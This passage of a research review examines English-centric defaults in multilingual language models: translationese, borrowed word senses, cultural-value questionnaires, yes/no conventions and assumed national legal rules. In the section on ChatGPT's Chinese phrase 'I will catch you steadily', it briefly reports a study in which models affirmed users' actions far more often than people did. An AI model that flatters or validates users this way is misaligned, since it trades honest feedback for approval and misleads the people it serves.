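| Written directly by Gemini | 60.2% | 56.6% |
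| Written directly by Llama | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| Human speech translated by Gemini | 100% | 99.6% |
| Human speech translated by Llama | 100% | 95.3% |

Models' German often resembles a translation, but much less often than actual translations do. If Gemini composed each speech in English and then translated it, the German it writes directly would probably score closer to 100%.

The classifier might have reacted to machine style in general, so Valentini and colleagues ran the same test in English. Their English classifier also labelled some model text as translated. They then repeated the experiment using only speeches by confirmed native speakers. The classifiers were less accurate on these speeches (97% in German and 89% in Spanish), but the English one now labelled almost no model text as translated. The share of model text labelled as translated was still 18 to 26 points higher in German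 than in English, which supports the view that the German classifier was reacting to more than machine style.

In German, one of the clearest signs of native writing is frequent use of *auch* ("also"), while *äußerst* ("extremely") points to translation. The models mostly avoided *äußerst* but used *auch* about as often as translators did. Valentini and colleagues found more widely that the models avoided rare, conspicuous signs of translation but used common words at frequencies closer to those of translated text than of native writing.

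Llama's Spanish shows how such a classifier can go wrong. The classifier treats frequent use of *el* ("the") as a sign of translation, and Llama used *el* less than half as often as Gemini or people did. Llama's low score may therefore reflect its unusually rare use of *el* rather than native-sounding Spanish. The classifier even labelled the Spanish that Llama wrote directly as translated more often than the Spanish that Google Translate produced from Llama's English.

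The models scored lower in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish, although they were trained on much less text in Greek and Pashto. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the training data contains fewer translations into Greek and Pashto, or that English patterns are harder to suppress in German and Spanish because those languages are more like English. This seems to conflict with the results of Guo and colleagues, who found a larger vocabulary gap in Chinese than in French and linked it to Chinese differing more from English.

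The two findings are compatible if a model's text can be unnatural without resembling a translation. Guo and colleagues measured distance from native writing, while Valentini and colleagues measured resemblance to translated text. A model that is weak in Pashto could write it badly in ways no translator would. The Pashto result is also less certain, because the Pashto classifier was only 87.5% accurate and the researchers trained it on short Wikipedia passages instead of speeches.

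Text that resembles a translation does not necessarily show English influence. The German and Spanish classifiers were trained on translations from English, so they may have learned English patterns, but they may also have learned traces that any translation leaves, such as simpler wording. A second classifier trained on translations from another language, such as French, would help separate the two. Valentini and colleagues also cannot tell whether the models convert English into German internally or imitate translated German in their training data.

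Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 are almost two years old. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on model style up to October 2026, found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

### What native readers notice

Valentini and colleagues also asked a native reader in each language to label 60 single sentences as translated or not. The German reader labelled none of Gemini's direct sentences as translated, but 37.5% of Llama's. The Spanish reader labelled 28.6% of each model's direct sentences as translated.

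The researchers take this as a sign that models avoid the kind of translationese people notice, perhaps because developers tune them on people's preferences. Most of the readers' explanations cited odd words or word combinations, which would not reveal that *auch* is too rare. However, the 60 sentences covered several kinds of human and machine text, so the percentages are based on only about seven or eight sentences per model. The readers were co-authors of the study, and they saw one sentence at a time, while the classifier had whole passages.

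*Exploratory Study on the Impact of English Bias* (Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux, 2024), a closer human analysis of Dutch and French text written by language models, did find English influence. On average, 16% of the annotated linguistic errors and peculiarities had a clear link to English. The influence appeared in every model and condition tested. It was probably weaker in GEITje, a model with extra training on Dutch, which also made fewer errors overall.

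The other 84% had no clear link to English, so most of what was wrong or odd in these texts may have had other causes. But 16% could also be too low, because annotators can trace a literal translation of an English idiom to its source but have nothing specific to mark when a word is used too often or too rarely.

### Word meanings carried over from English

Some literal translations involve a single word. English "tie" can mean a necktie, a draw in a game or something that binds, but French *cravate* mainly means a necktie. One model wrote *Les arbres étaient liés avec des cravates*, "The trees were tied with neckties". *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026) calls this language spilling and measures it in 16 models and nine languages.

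The researchers chose the 100 English words with the most senses in WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, and had GPT-4o translate each one. They then asked the models, in the target language, to give five meanings of each translated word and three example sentences per meaning. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the meanings against dictionary entries. The spilling rate is the share of meanings Gemini rejected.

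Llama 3.1 8B had the highest average rate, at 41%. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model pretrained on an unusually large share of non-English text, had the lowest, at 20%. This fits the idea that more non-English text helps, but the benefit varied by language. Apertus had the lowest rates of any model in Russian (9%) and Chinese (13%), but its rate in Japanese (37%) was higher than that of most other models.

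The task requires five meanings even when a word has only two or three, so a rate of 20% does not mean that models misuse one word in five. A French speaker who had to find five meanings for *cravate* might also invent some. Badanin and colleagues describe the task as a stress test for ranking models, which makes sense because better models should run out of real meanings later. But they did not give it to native speakers, so nobody knows what a normal rate would be.

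The results for Spanish suggest that the dictionaries matter too. The average rate was about 41% in Spanish but only 19% to 21% in Italian, French and Portuguese. English is unlikely to interfere twice as much with Spanish as with its closest relatives. Badanin and colleagues list uneven dictionary coverage as one possible reason, along with differences in training data and in how much Spanish borrows from English. The judge also introduces error, since only 77% of its decisions matched those of native speakers.

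The researchers tested whether the rejected meanings came from English by translating those produced by Llama models into English and checking them against an English dictionary. About 70% were valid in English. This is better evidence of English influence than the spilling rate, which also counts meanings the models invented.

Still, some of the 70% may be accidental matches, because the researchers picked words with as many English senses as possible, which gave an invented meaning a good chance of matching one. A genuine French sense missing from the French dictionary might also appear in the English one. Checking the same meanings against a German or Spanish dictionary would show how much of the 70% is specific to English.

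Badanin and colleagues also cite a 2025 test by Samuel Cahyawijaya and colleagues of words that have the same spelling but different meanings in two languages. German *Angel*, for example, means "fishing rod". Models tended to choose the meaning from the language with more training text. This suggests that they favour the dominant language in a pair, which is often but not always English.

### "I will catch you steadily"

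Ordinary users have also noticed unnatural phrases. In 2026, Chinese users of ChatGPT were making fun of its habit of telling them 我会稳稳地接住你, literally "I will catch you steadily". *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese*, Wilkins's article for the news site Futurism, summarises a report on the phrase by Zeyi Yang of *Wired*. ChatGPT used the phrase to show that it was willing to talk about a person's feelings. Users found it irritating, and some drew ChatGPT as a giant airbag waiting to break someone's fall.

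The Chinese phrase may be an overly literal translation of "I've got you", which an English speaker might say to comfort a friend. If so, the phrase would be an English-centric default in how to console someone.

Wilkins reports a different explanation, which does not depend on English. When people rate a model's answers during training, they tend to favour familiar phrases, and the model learns to repeat a few of them far too often. Max Spero, who runs the AI-text detection company Pangram, told *Wired* that developers have no way to teach a model that a good phrase stops being good after ten uses.

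A soothing phrase could plausibly earn higher ratings. Wu and colleagues report that a 2026 study of 11 models found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and that participants preferred the assistants that validated them. The study covered approval in general, not this phrase or Chinese in particular.

Both explanations could be true, since translation could supply a phrase that ratings then make more frequent. But ChatGPT also overuses 砍一刀 (roughly "help me cut the price") with Chinese users, and that phrase clearly didn't start in English, since it is a slogan from the Chinese shopping platform Pinduoduo.

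The complaints show that the phrase occurs and that many native speakers find it strange, which a statistical measure may miss. They can't show how often it occurs, because nobody posts about conversations without it. Wu and colleagues add that replies in the same online discussion are not independent, since their writers have seen the same examples.

Researchers also need to check native usage. Wu and colleagues describe Chinese social media posts that criticise ChatGPT for constantly setting up contrasts, but another writer points out that people use the same construction in ordinary prose. For "I will catch you steadily", researchers could compare ChatGPT's replies with Chinese counsellors' replies to the same messages. They could also test whether ChatGPT uses "I've got you" just as often in English. If it does not, the overuse is less likely to come from literal translation.

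### AI suggestions and people's own writing

If models carry English conventions into other languages, people who write with their help might pick up those conventions. The closest experiment is in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024). It studies Indian and American styles of writing in English, so it provides only indirect evidence about conventions in other languages, but it has a baseline for both groups of writers.

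The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each participant wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words each: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite celebrity, one about a favourite festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks off. About half the participants received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with a key press.

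The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, then measured the similarity of each pair of essays on the same subject. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The essays also became more alike within each country, so some of the change came from both groups adopting the model's phrasing.

To see which group's writing shifted more toward the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared essays that one group wrote with AI to essays that the other wrote without it. Using AI moved Indians' essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' and Americans' essays 0.12 closer to Indians'. The researchers conclude that the suggestions push Indian writers toward American style more than the reverse.

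This difference is small, and the Indian participants also relied more on the suggestions, which supplied about 53% of the text in their essays, compared with 42% for the Americans. Their essays would therefore be expected to change more even if the model favoured neither group's style. The significance tests also overstate the evidence, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when the same 118 people wrote all of them.

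Vocabulary shows more clearly which group moved toward the other. Without AI, Indian participants used a less varied vocabulary than American participants. With AI, the Indian participants' vocabulary became more varied and the difference disappeared, while the Americans' stayed about the same. Grammar correction does not seem to explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

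The emails suggest that the change went beyond subject matter. They contain few references to food or festivals, yet a classifier that used only the emails identified the writer's country 83% of the time when people wrote without AI and 60% of the time when they wrote with it. Since 36 of the 65 people who used AI were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time.

The suggestions had an obvious Western slant. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Its first suggestion for a celebrity never matched the person an Indian participant wrote about. Most participants ignored these suggestions. Nearly the same share of Indians wrote about Christmas with AI (five of 36) as without it (three of 24). Sushi appeared in three Indian essays written with AI and in none written without it.

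The descriptions changed more visibly than the choices. One participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali, while another writing with AI described a time of family gatherings, gifts, "happiness and warmth". With AI, essays on biryani lost details such as the Malabar style of cooking and the lemon pickle served with it, and gained phrases like "rich flavors and spices". The writers using AI were still describing an Indian festival or dish, but in terms that an outsider might use.

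## Questionnaires on values and thinking style

Psychologists have long used questionnaires to compare what people in China and the United States value and how they explain events. Researchers now give similar questionnaires to language models. A model with an English-centric default would answer in Chinese much as Americans answer in English. Researchers disagree about whether the prompt language changes a model's answers at all.

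### GPT-4 and ERNIE in Chinese and English

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, tested models on social orientation and cognitive style. People with an independent social orientation put their own goals first, while those with an interdependent one give more weight to harmony and shared norms. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) gives the example of a meeting in which an independent person might voice a dissenting opinion that an interdependent person would keep to themselves.

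Cognitive style is a person's habitual way of processing information. *Culture and Attention*, an article about research on people, describes analytic cognition as focusing on objects and holistic cognition as attending to objects in relation to their context. Psychologists associate an analytic style and independent orientation with North America, and a holistic style and interdependent orientation with East Asia.

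Lu and colleagues used seven measures, four of social orientation and three of cognitive style. The table gives examples.

| Measure | Sample item | More interdependent or holistic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Collectivism scale | "I respect decisions made by my group" | Stronger agreement |
| Overlapping circles | Choose the pair of circles that shows how close a person is to family or colleagues | More overlap |
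| Causes of behaviour | Rate how far someone's personality or situation explains what they did | More weight on the situation |
| Logic against intuition | All things made of plants are healthy; cigarettes are made of plants; so cigarettes are healthy | Reject the argument |
| Expectation of change | How likely are two fighting kindergartners to become lovers as adults? | Higher probability |

The models were ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, and a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Each answered every measure 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. Both gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese. Zhang and Lu described the effects as medium to large by the standards of behavioural science in an interview for *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026).

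The language also affected practical advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes a test in which GPT-4 had to choose a slogan for an insurance company. It favoured "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and leaned toward "Your family's future, your promise" in Chinese.

These results are evidence against complete uniformity but are consistent with an English-centric default, because the models' Chinese answers could have shifted slightly and still been closer to the American ones.

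### Sun and Wang's eight models

In *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) object that each measure had only 4 to 12 items and that two models cannot represent language models in general. Asking the same few questions 100 times shows how consistently a model answers them, but not whether it would answer other questions the same way. They also criticise Lu and colleagues for not releasing the items and prompts, since many published psychological scales are probably in the models' training data.

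Sun and Wang did not have the original items, so they wrote 30 to 60 new ones for each of four experiments. They tested four American models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4) and four Chinese ones (DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 30B, Kimi K2 and ERNIE 4.5). The differences below are the average score in Chinese minus the average score in English.

| Experiment | Overall difference | Models with a significant difference |
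|---|---|---|
| Chance that a situation improves (0 to 1) | 0.005 | DeepSeek +0.025, Qwen +0.015 |
| Causes of behaviour (1 to 7) | 0.023 | Qwen +0.57, GPT −0.18, ERNIE −0.18 |
| Logical arguments (yes or no) | 0.000 | None |
| Change in relationships (1 to 7) | −0.004 | GPT +0.23, Kimi −0.30 |

The general effect of language disappeared. In the first experiment, adding a sentence about how people grow and change raised the scores by 0.165, about 30 times the effect of language, so the experiment could clearly detect other influences. Language still affected some individual models. GPT-4.1 predicted more change in relationships when it answered in Chinese, as Lu and colleagues would expect, but Kimi predicted less. In a four-item repeat of the circles task, only ERNIE's choices depended on the language.

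However, Sun and Wang's experiments differ from Lu and colleagues' in ways that could hide an effect. They tested newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. In the experiment on causes of behaviour, they told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, which removes much of the difference that the prompt language was supposed to make. Their sample instructions also tell models not to assume anything about cultural background and to give a neutral rating when a scenario lacks detail. Following these instructions would suppress any cultural default a model had.

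Some of the new items also measure something different from the originals. Sun and Wang present the first experiment as a replacement for the collectivism scales, but its sample item, about how likely two people in conflict are to get on better over time, resembles the original question about change more than a question about loyalty to a group. For causes of behaviour, they report one average per model instead of separate scores for personality and situation, so Qwen's higher score in Chinese does not show whether its answers favoured personality or situation.

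The critique therefore gives good reason not to generalise from GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 to all models, but it does not refute the original result for those two. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the original study, declined the critique, saying it did not fundamentally challenge the study's conclusions. Lu and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but Zhang and Lu told Dolan in January 2026 that readers should be cautious about applying the findings to other models or versions. They still expected similar patterns to appear more broadly.

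### American and Chinese models in both languages

A model's country of origin might matter as much as the prompt language. To separate the two, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tested American and Chinese models in both English and Chinese. They used GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 for text, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0 for images. Each combination of model and language produced 100 answers per task.

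In one task, the image models drew a landscape with a house, a tree, a river, a person and a horizon, and could add other objects. In another, the text models described a picture. In studies of people, East Asians drew and mentioned more of the surroundings. A third task was to choose which two of three things belong together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. Americans more often pair the seagull with the dog because both are animals, while East Asians more often pair it with the sky, where it flies.

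| Measure | Chinese prompts | English prompts | Compared with the human difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a generated landscape | 10.7 | 8.9 | Same direction |
| Objects in a written description | 10.1 | 10.9 | Opposite |
| Individual causes of behaviour | 4.68 | 4.74 | Same direction |
| Collective causes of behaviour | 3.05 | 2.93 | Same direction |
| Pairing by relationship, both models | 7.10 | 7.04 | No clear difference |
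| Pairing by relationship, GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 | Same direction |
| Pairing by relationship, ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 | Opposite |

Hu and colleagues report no overall effect of language on pairing. But the GPT-4o row, calculated from their published averages, shows two large effects in opposite directions, with GPT-4o choosing more relationship-based pairs in Chinese and ERNIE choosing fewer. An average near zero can therefore mean that language has no effect or that it affects models differently. Sun and Wang's average for relationships also combines effects in both directions.

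A model's origin did not predict its answers well either. DALL-E 3 drew more objects than the Chinese image model (11.5 compared with 8.1), but ERNIE mentioned more objects in its descriptions than GPT-4o did (12.3 compared with 8.7).

The object counts are a poor measure of holistic thinking in a model. The research on people concerns background objects, while Hu and colleagues counted every object in the description, so a model that writes longer answers can score higher without focusing more on the background. Hu and colleagues suspect that models are simply wordier in English.

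Questions about feelings had a similar problem. Americans tend to want excited states more than Chinese people do, and Chinese people tend to want calm ones more. In English, the models gave higher ratings to both, and ERNIE gave calm feelings the maximum rating in all 100 English runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to post-training that rewards a cheerful, helpful manner. A model that always gives the top rating reveals little about whose preferences it follows.

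### Value scores from debate statements

The other main instrument comes from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who described national cultures along six dimensions. Power distance, for example, is how readily people accept unequal authority, and uncertainty avoidance is how strongly they prefer certainty to ambiguity. Each country has a survey-based score from about 0 to 100 on each dimension. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists recent scores for the United States and China, shown in the next table.

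Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) wanted a test closer to ordinary conversation than a survey. For *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, they collected 281 statements from the debate site Kialo, such as "Organ donation should be mandatory". They had four models, GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 72B, label each statement with the values that agreement would express, on a scale from −2 to +2. They then asked the same models, in English and in Chinese, whether they agreed with each statement.

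The table shows how GPT's and DeepSeek's scores changed when the prompts were in Chinese. The changes are rescaled to a range of 0 to 100 so they can be compared with the country scores. An asterisk marks the changes that Negru and colleagues identify as statistically significant.

| Dimension | US score | China score | Human gap | Change in GPT | Change in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 40 | 80 | +40 | −3.8 | −5.3* |
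| Individualism | 60 | 43 | −17 | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| Achievement | 62 | 66 | +4 | −2.8 | +2.5 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 46 | 30 | −16 | +6.5* | 0.0 |
| Long-term orientation | 50 | 77 | +27 | +11.5* | −2.3* |
| Indulgence | 68 | 24 | −44 | +8.0 | +3.3 |

Only one of the four significant changes, GPT's on long-term orientation, goes from the American score toward the Chinese one, and it covers less than half the gap. DeepSeek's answers showed less acceptance of unequal authority in Chinese than in English, although Chinese people accept it more than Americans do. The comparison is rough, because nobody gave the 281 statements to people in either country, but most changes are clearly small.

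Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the values of the country in which they were developed. Their main comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it includes only the statements on which the American and Chinese models disagreed. Across all relevant statements, DeepSeek's power-distance score in Chinese was lower than GPT's in English, although Qwen fitted the Chinese pattern better.

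### Effect sizes and translated scales

A statistically significant difference can be tiny, and for language models even a "large" one can be. Psychologists often report Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual answers:

$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{Chinese}}-\bar{x}_{\text{English}}}{s}$$

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The spread s reflects differences between individuals in a study of people, but in a study of one model it reflects how much the model's answers vary when someone repeats the question, which may be very little. Hu and colleagues found an average rating for calm feelings of 4.93 in English and 4.72 in Chinese. The difference was only 0.21 points, but d was 0.92 because the ratings barely varied. The "medium to large" effects that Lu and colleagues found may therefore not be comparable to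 medium to large effects in people.

Many of these instruments were written in English and then translated, and the wording of a scale can also create a difference between languages. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* reports that models rated people higher than AI systems on emotional perceptiveness in English, but rated the two about equally in Chinese. The Chinese phrase, *shàn jiě rén yì*, means being considerate more than being sensitive to emotions, so the models may have been responding to a different question.

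This problem is worse for the debate statements. Negru and colleagues translated them with Google Translate and had no Chinese speaker check the results. Some statements also concern American or British politics, such as the Electoral College or Brexit.

### Switching the language or naming the country

Researchers can also name a country without changing the language of the prompt. Lu and colleagues told the models in English, "You are an average person born and living in China." The answers then became more interdependent and holistic, much like those the models gave in Chinese. Lu and colleagues present this as a way for users to adjust the models, while Sun and Wang see it as a sign that the tendencies are shallow. Both groups agree that a short instruction can change the answers, and that models reproduce patterns in text without having a culture of their own.

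Instructing a model to answer as a Chinese person draws on its knowledge or assumptions about Chinese people, while prompting it in Chinese shows what a Chinese-speaking user gets without requesting a Chinese perspective. If the instruction changes the answers a lot and the language changes them little, the model has some relevant knowledge that it does not apply by default.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek’s WEIRD Behavior*, found this pattern with a 24-question Hofstede survey. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two versions of DeepSeek. Each model completed the survey 20 times per condition. They measured a model's distance from a country by adding up the differences between their scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. The table gives the average distance from China across the six models.

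| Prompt | Distance from China |
|---|---|
| English, no country named | 225 |
| Chinese, no country named | 191 |
| Chinese, naming China | 177 |
| English, naming China | 158 |

Switching to Chinese reduced the distance by 15%, and naming China in an English prompt reduced it by 30%. The models differed widely. GPT-4.1 came close to the Chinese scores when it answered in Chinese. Both DeepSeek models stayed nearer to the American scores in every condition, even when the prompt was in Chinese and named China. GPT-5's answers in Chinese were also fairly close to the American scores.

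These distances look like direct evidence of an American default, but part of the lean may come from the scoring. Luther and Brown calculate each dimension from four questions. For individualism, the formula is

$$\mathrm{IDV}=35(m_{04}-m_{01})+35(m_{09}-m_{06})+C$$

where each m is the average answer to the numbered question and C is a constant that the researchers choose. They chose it so that the models' results on each dimension were centred on 50. With the country scores in the previous table, a model that scored exactly 50 on everything would be 54 points from the United States and 126 from China. Luther and Brown would count it as strongly aligned with the United States, since their limit for strong alignment is 90. The changes between prompts are more informative than the distances themselves, because C stays the same.

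The questions also make it hard to distinguish a model's knowledge from its defaults. To make sure the models would answer, Luther and Brown asked about "the average person" instead of "you". When asked in Chinese, a model could reasonably take this to mean the average Chinese person, even if the prompt named no country.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separates language from country more cleanly by comparing prompts that name the same country but are written in either English or the country's own language. The local language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, by about the same amount. Like the results for pairing, this suggests the effect of language depends on the model.

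The language of a prompt sometimes has a larger effect than naming a country. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o read about a friend with symptoms of depression and rated how likely it was to recommend a therapist. Its ratings averaged 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, while placing the friend in China or the United States made no significant difference. However, the country had a larger effect than the language on how depressed GPT-4o judged the friend to be. Language can therefore affect a model's advice even when it hardly changes the model's assessment of the problem. Without answers from Chinese speakers, it is unclear whether 72 is close to their convention.

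### Value defaults in generated images

The contrast between language and country also appears in generated images. Lyu and colleagues prompted six image generators with 960 scenes that don't specify which values to show, such as a teacher and students communicating in a classroom. The picture might show the teacher lecturing while students raise their hands, or the teacher leaning in to listen to a student. Three AI models classified the values expressed in each picture by majority vote.

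For each dimension, the score is

$$S=\frac{n_A-n_B}{n_A+n_B+n_{\text{both}}}$$

where the three counts are the pictures that express only one value, only its opposite, or both. If 10 pictures show only hierarchy, 80 show only equality and 10 show both, the power-distance score is (10 − 80)/100 = −0.7, which is about the average across the six generators.

Naming China instead of the United States in the prompt raised the pictures' power-distance score by 0.31 in English and 0.28 in Chinese. A change of 0.31 means a net shift of 31 in every 100 pictures that express a value. The individualism score fell by 0.22 in English and 0.18 in Chinese. Switching from English to Chinese with no country named changed no dimension by more than 0.09 on average. For example, when the prompt set a meeting between a guest and a higher-status host in China, Google's Nano Banana 2 drew the guest bowing slightly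 and offering an object with both hands. With no country named, it drew the two talking face to face.

Pictures from prompts that named no country were generally closer to those set in the United States than to those set in China, especially when the prompts were in English. Adding "the United States" to an English prompt changed no dimension by more than 0.06 on average. This is evidence that the generators have an American default, treating an unspecified place much as they treat the United States.

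All six image generators favoured care and quality of life over achievement, although the United States scores 62 out of 100 on achievement. They also strongly favoured long-term orientation, on which China scores well above the United States. The pictures therefore do not necessarily reflect the values Americans report in surveys. A general preference for friendly, harmonious scenes could explain part of this pattern without any influence from American values.

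The scoring is somewhat uncertain because the automatic judgements agreed with the majority of five human reviewers in only about 80% of cases, on a sample of 20 pictures. Some of the values may also come from the way several systems rewrite the user's prompt before generating a picture. One English prompt described a person acting on their choice between a family celebration and an enjoyable plan of their own. The rewriting model for HiDream, one of the six generators, changed this to a joyful person on a mountain summit and left out the family.

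## Tests in which answers change with the prompt language

The language of a prompt has weak and inconsistent effects on most value questionnaires, but it changes answers substantially on some other tasks. For example, when someone asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance without naming a country, models often describe China's rules and almost never American ones. Such results are the strongest evidence that models do not always follow English conventions. They do not show that models answer as native speakers would, because none of the studies below gave the same items to native speakers of each language.

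### What "yes" means after a negative question

Answering "yes" to a negative question can mean opposite things in different languages. If the question is "Do you not agree with what Finn did?", "yes" in a polarity-based system affirms the verb and means "I agree". In a truth-based system, it confirms the negative statement and means "I do not agree". Linguists usually class English as polarity-based and Japanese as truth-based. German and French have an extra word for rejecting a negative, *doch* and *si* respectively.

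*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested how eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, use these words in six languages. The models read up to 105 short stories about acceptable, disputed or wrong behaviour and judged the main character's actions. The researchers varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer, and collected 1.1 million replies.

In the part on negative questions, the models had to start their sentence with yes or no. Claude Sonnet 5 read each whole sentence to determine the judgement it expressed, and used that to work out what the opening word meant. A model that wrote "Yes, I do not agree" had used the truth-based system. The table gives the share of replies that followed the polarity-based system, averaged over the eight models.

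| Type of question | English | French | German | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| "Wasn't it wrong?" | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.21 | – | 0.41 |
| "Do you not agree?" | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

On questions like "Wasn't it wrong?", every model's share was at least 0.91 in English and at most 0.41 in Chinese. A model that reused its English answers in Chinese would not produce this gap.

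However, the Chinese and English questions are not exact equivalents. The Chinese ones, such as 没有错吗, negate the word "wrong" directly, so they are closer to "Was it not wrong?" An English speaker who asks "Wasn't it wrong?" is often suggesting that it was, and "yes" agrees. When the English question has a separate "not", as in "Do you not agree?", the English share drops to 0.22, almost the same as the Chinese share of 0.21. Part of the gap may therefore come from the type of negation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their question groups do not separate grammar from other differences in wording.

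The "Do you not agree?" questions are better matched. On these questions, the models' share of polarity-based answers is lower in English than in the other five languages, although linguists usually describe English as polarity-based.

When asked "Do you not oppose it?" in Japanese, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8 mostly used the polarity-based system, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 luna and Mistral Medium 3.5 mostly used the truth-based one that linguists attribute to Japanese. No model used the polarity-based system in more than half of its English replies to the corresponding questions, so copying its own English habit would have pushed a model away from polarity-based answers in Japanese, even though those answers might look like English influence.

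Human speakers are not consistent either, and both kinds of answer occur within a single language. Huang and colleagues compare their results with linguistic studies and recorded conversations, but nobody has asked people the same questions about the same stories. The results are good evidence that the answers are not uniform across prompt languages, but it is unknown whether they match those of native speakers.

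### Moral judgements across languages

Models usually expressed the same judgement even when they used "yes" differently. If "yes" is always counted as affirming the word in the question, the opening word contradicted the rest of the sentence in 31% of replies to negative questions and 3% of replies to plain questions. Yet the judgements in those sentences closely matched the ones models gave when they could phrase their answers freely, with a typical correlation of 0.94 across stories. Counting every "yes" as approval in a survey could therefore make a difference in answering habits look like a difference in values.

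Huang and colleagues also compared each model's judgements across languages, using plain questions with two lettered answers, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did". A model's scores on all the stories in one language make up a profile, so eight models in six languages give 48 profiles.

Because all the models condemn the worst acts, the researchers took each model's score for a story and subtracted the eight models' average for that story in the same language. If a model scores a Japanese story 0.9 for wrongness and the average is 0.6, its Japanese profile records +0.3 for that story, with a further adjustment for the model's overall severity. For 39 of the 48 profiles, the most similar other profile belonged to the same model in another language, compared with about five expected by chance.

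The subtraction also removes any change that all the models share, such as greater severity in Japanese. The unadjusted scores retain such changes, yet they differed by an average of only 0.10 between two languages for the same model, compared with 0.15 between two models in the same language, so judgements depended more on the model than on the language. The match was much weaker, at 15 of 48, when models answered in free sentences. Huang and colleagues suggest that those scores are mostly near the two ends of the scale, which leaves fewer differences for telling models apart.

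A model that applied English speakers' moral views in every language would also show this stability. Most of the stories come from a set with published human ratings in English, but there are no matching ratings for the other five languages. The experiment is therefore evidence against a collapse toward English in how models answer, but not in what they judge to be wrong.

### Which country's rules models assume

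Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave 60 prompts, each in English and Chinese, to four American and three Chinese models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek. The prompts named legal and administrative topics but no country, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" (失业保险制度及其覆盖范围). Each model answered every prompt three times, once with no added instruction, once with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and once with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 responses described.

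The table shows the results without an added instruction, in percent.

| Models and prompt language | US | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American models, English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| American models, Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| Chinese models, English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| Chinese models, Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |

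When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5% of the English responses described American rules and 53.3% of the Chinese responses described China's. All seven models shifted in the same direction under all three instructions. The developer's country mattered less than the prompt language. With the single-answer instruction, the Chinese models described American rules in 81% of their English responses, compared with 70% for the American models.

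US rules accounted for at most 6% of the Chinese responses from either group of models under any instruction. A model with an English-centric default would describe US rules to a Chinese speaker, so this result is the clearest counterexample to a general collapse toward English.

This success is limited because the model has to guess where the user lives, and a Chinese speaker in Canada needs Canadian rules. English prompts led to more cautious responses, which often compared several countries or described general principles. Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for the user's location or state which country an answer applies to.

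The Chinese prompts may also have pointed the models toward mainland China. They use simplified characters, and at least one contains the mainland's legal term for a review of official decisions, 行政复议. The researchers tried to remove local terminology but acknowledge that translated wording and hidden instructions from the companies could contribute to the difference. Repeating the test in the traditional characters used in Taiwan would show how much of the difference comes from the Chinese language and how much from cues to the mainland. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large, since a second annotator agreed with the first on 83% of a sample of 150 responses.

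### Political answers in Chinese and English

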